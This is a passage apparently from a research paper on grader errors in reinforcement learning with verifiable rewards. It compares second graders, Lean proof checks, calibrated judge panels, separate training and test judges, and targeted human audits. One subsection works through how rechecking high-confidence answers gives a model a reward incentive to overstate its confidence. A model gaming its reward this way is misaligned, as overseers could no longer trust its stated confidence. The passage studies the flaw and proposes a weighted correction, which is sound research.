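Better labels make a correction unnecessary. Because rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, a trainer can send only the rejections to a second grader. TinyV does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues got their 2.3-point gain by combining rules with a model-based grader, which increased training time by 25.7%. Replacing math-verify with xVerify, a far more accurate model-based checker, added only 0.8 points.

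A small gain in accuracy can come with a large gain in confidence. Suppose a rule rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones. A second grader then accepts 80% of the wrongly rejected answers, but also 10% of the rightly rejected ones. If an answer has probability p = 0.99 of being correct, the probability s that it is accepted rises from 0.89 to 0.97. If p = 0.1, s rises from 0.10 to 0.20.

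The second grader's false positive rate is crucial for doubtful answers, but the TinyV results do not include it. The method can correct false negatives caused by wording and notation, whether random or systematic. It doesn't recheck accepted answers, so it can't remove false positives. It also can't correct a wrong reference answer unless the second grader overrules it.

In mathematics, a formal proof can serve as a second grader for accepted answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the model's majority answer only if the proof checker Lean confirms it. Its average accuracy was close to that of training on the true answers (35.40 and 35.56 for one model). The method can catch mistakes that a model and a judge share, because Lean checks the proof independently of both. However, a program must first translate the question into formal language, and a wrong translation can still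 lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

A panel of judges is another option if trusted labels are available to calibrate it. Li compared panels that predicted which of two responses was better, fitting each on half of the labelled pairs and testing it on the other half. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, a calibrated panel of all 174 reward models had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Weak judges helped because their disagreement showed which cases were difficult, and even a judge that is usually wrong is informative once its votes are reversed.

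The panel's probability could replace c in the reward 2qc − q², which also works with fractional labels. The probability would have to be accurate for each kind of answer the model can recognise, because a panel calibrated only on average would still give too high a label to a misconception most of its members share.

### Different judges for training and testing

A trainer can also use one judge for the training labels and another for the test labels. Hoche and colleagues did this for their model that compares answers, labelling the training data with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the test data with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They had no particular reason to suspect that the labels depended on each other, and they did not measure the effect of using two judges. Using a second judge adds little work, since a trainer has to run a judge on the test answers anyway.

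Testing with a different judge changes only the measurement, so the model's confidence stays as it was. It can expose a habit that only the training judge rewards, such as a preference for some format, but shared misconceptions remain partly hidden. Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.815 for answers that have a 0.1 probability of being correct, and the test judge accepts half of the wrong answers and 95% of the correct ones. The judge accepts 54.5% of these answers overall, so the measured gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.27, while the real gap is 0.715. Both of Hoche and colleagues' judges also relied on stored reference answers, and changing the judge does not correct a wrong reference.

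### Targeted human checks

People are the most expensive graders, and high-confidence answers that the grader rejected are good ones for them to check first. In the earlier example with 5% bad references, the grader rejected about 60 of 1,000 high-confidence answers, 50 of them wrongly. Checking those 60 would repair 50 labels, while checking 60 at random would repair about three. This can catch false negatives of every kind, including those caused by wrong references and unusual formats, as long as the person checking does not rely on the stored answer.

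Wrong answers that the grader accepts are harder to find. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during RLVR training is generally not enough to detect these answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. The paper adds a correction based on auditing whether answers are correct. In experiments that included a language model, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and raised the share of correct responses. These results cover accuracy but not confidence.

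Audits of accepted answers should concentrate on questions where models often err. In law, about 63% of the answers that Mistral Large accepted in the earlier comparison were wrong, so most checks there would find a false positive. Gupta and Joshi report two results that support targeting. Repairing the 18 worst test suites in a set of programming tasks removed about half of the accepted errors that an audit had predicted. In training on majority-vote labels, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when those problems were well chosen, but not when they were picked at random.

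#### How targeting can distort the reward

Using stated confidence to choose which answers to recheck during training gives the model a new incentive to overstate its confidence. Suppose people recheck every rejected answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, and the grader has the usual error rates. An answer with a probability p = 0.6 of being correct normally has a probability s = 0.53 of being accepted, and honestly reporting s earns an RLCR reward of 0.281. If the model states 0.9 instead, people correct any false negative, which raises the acceptance probability to 0.62 and the reward to 0.306.

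One way around this is to do the checks before training, using the confidence of an earlier model, and to repair the stored references. The labels then no longer depend on what the model in training states. Another is to check some answers of every kind and to weight the corrections. If z is the human verdict and f the chance that someone checks an answer of this kind, the label becomes

c + (z − c)/f

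for a checked answer and stays at c for an unchecked one. Its average is z, so it corrects random and systematic errors alike, without any estimate of ρ+ or ρ−. It also removes the incentive to overstate, because a higher chance of being checked comes with a smaller weight.

This correction also adds noise. If people check 2% of the answers, each correction is weighted by 50. When the grader errs on a tenth of the answers and the true probability that an answer is correct is 0.9, the variance of the corrected label is about 55 times what it would be with a perfect grader. Checking a larger share of the answers where errors are likely reduces this variance, and answers that people always check add no extra noise.
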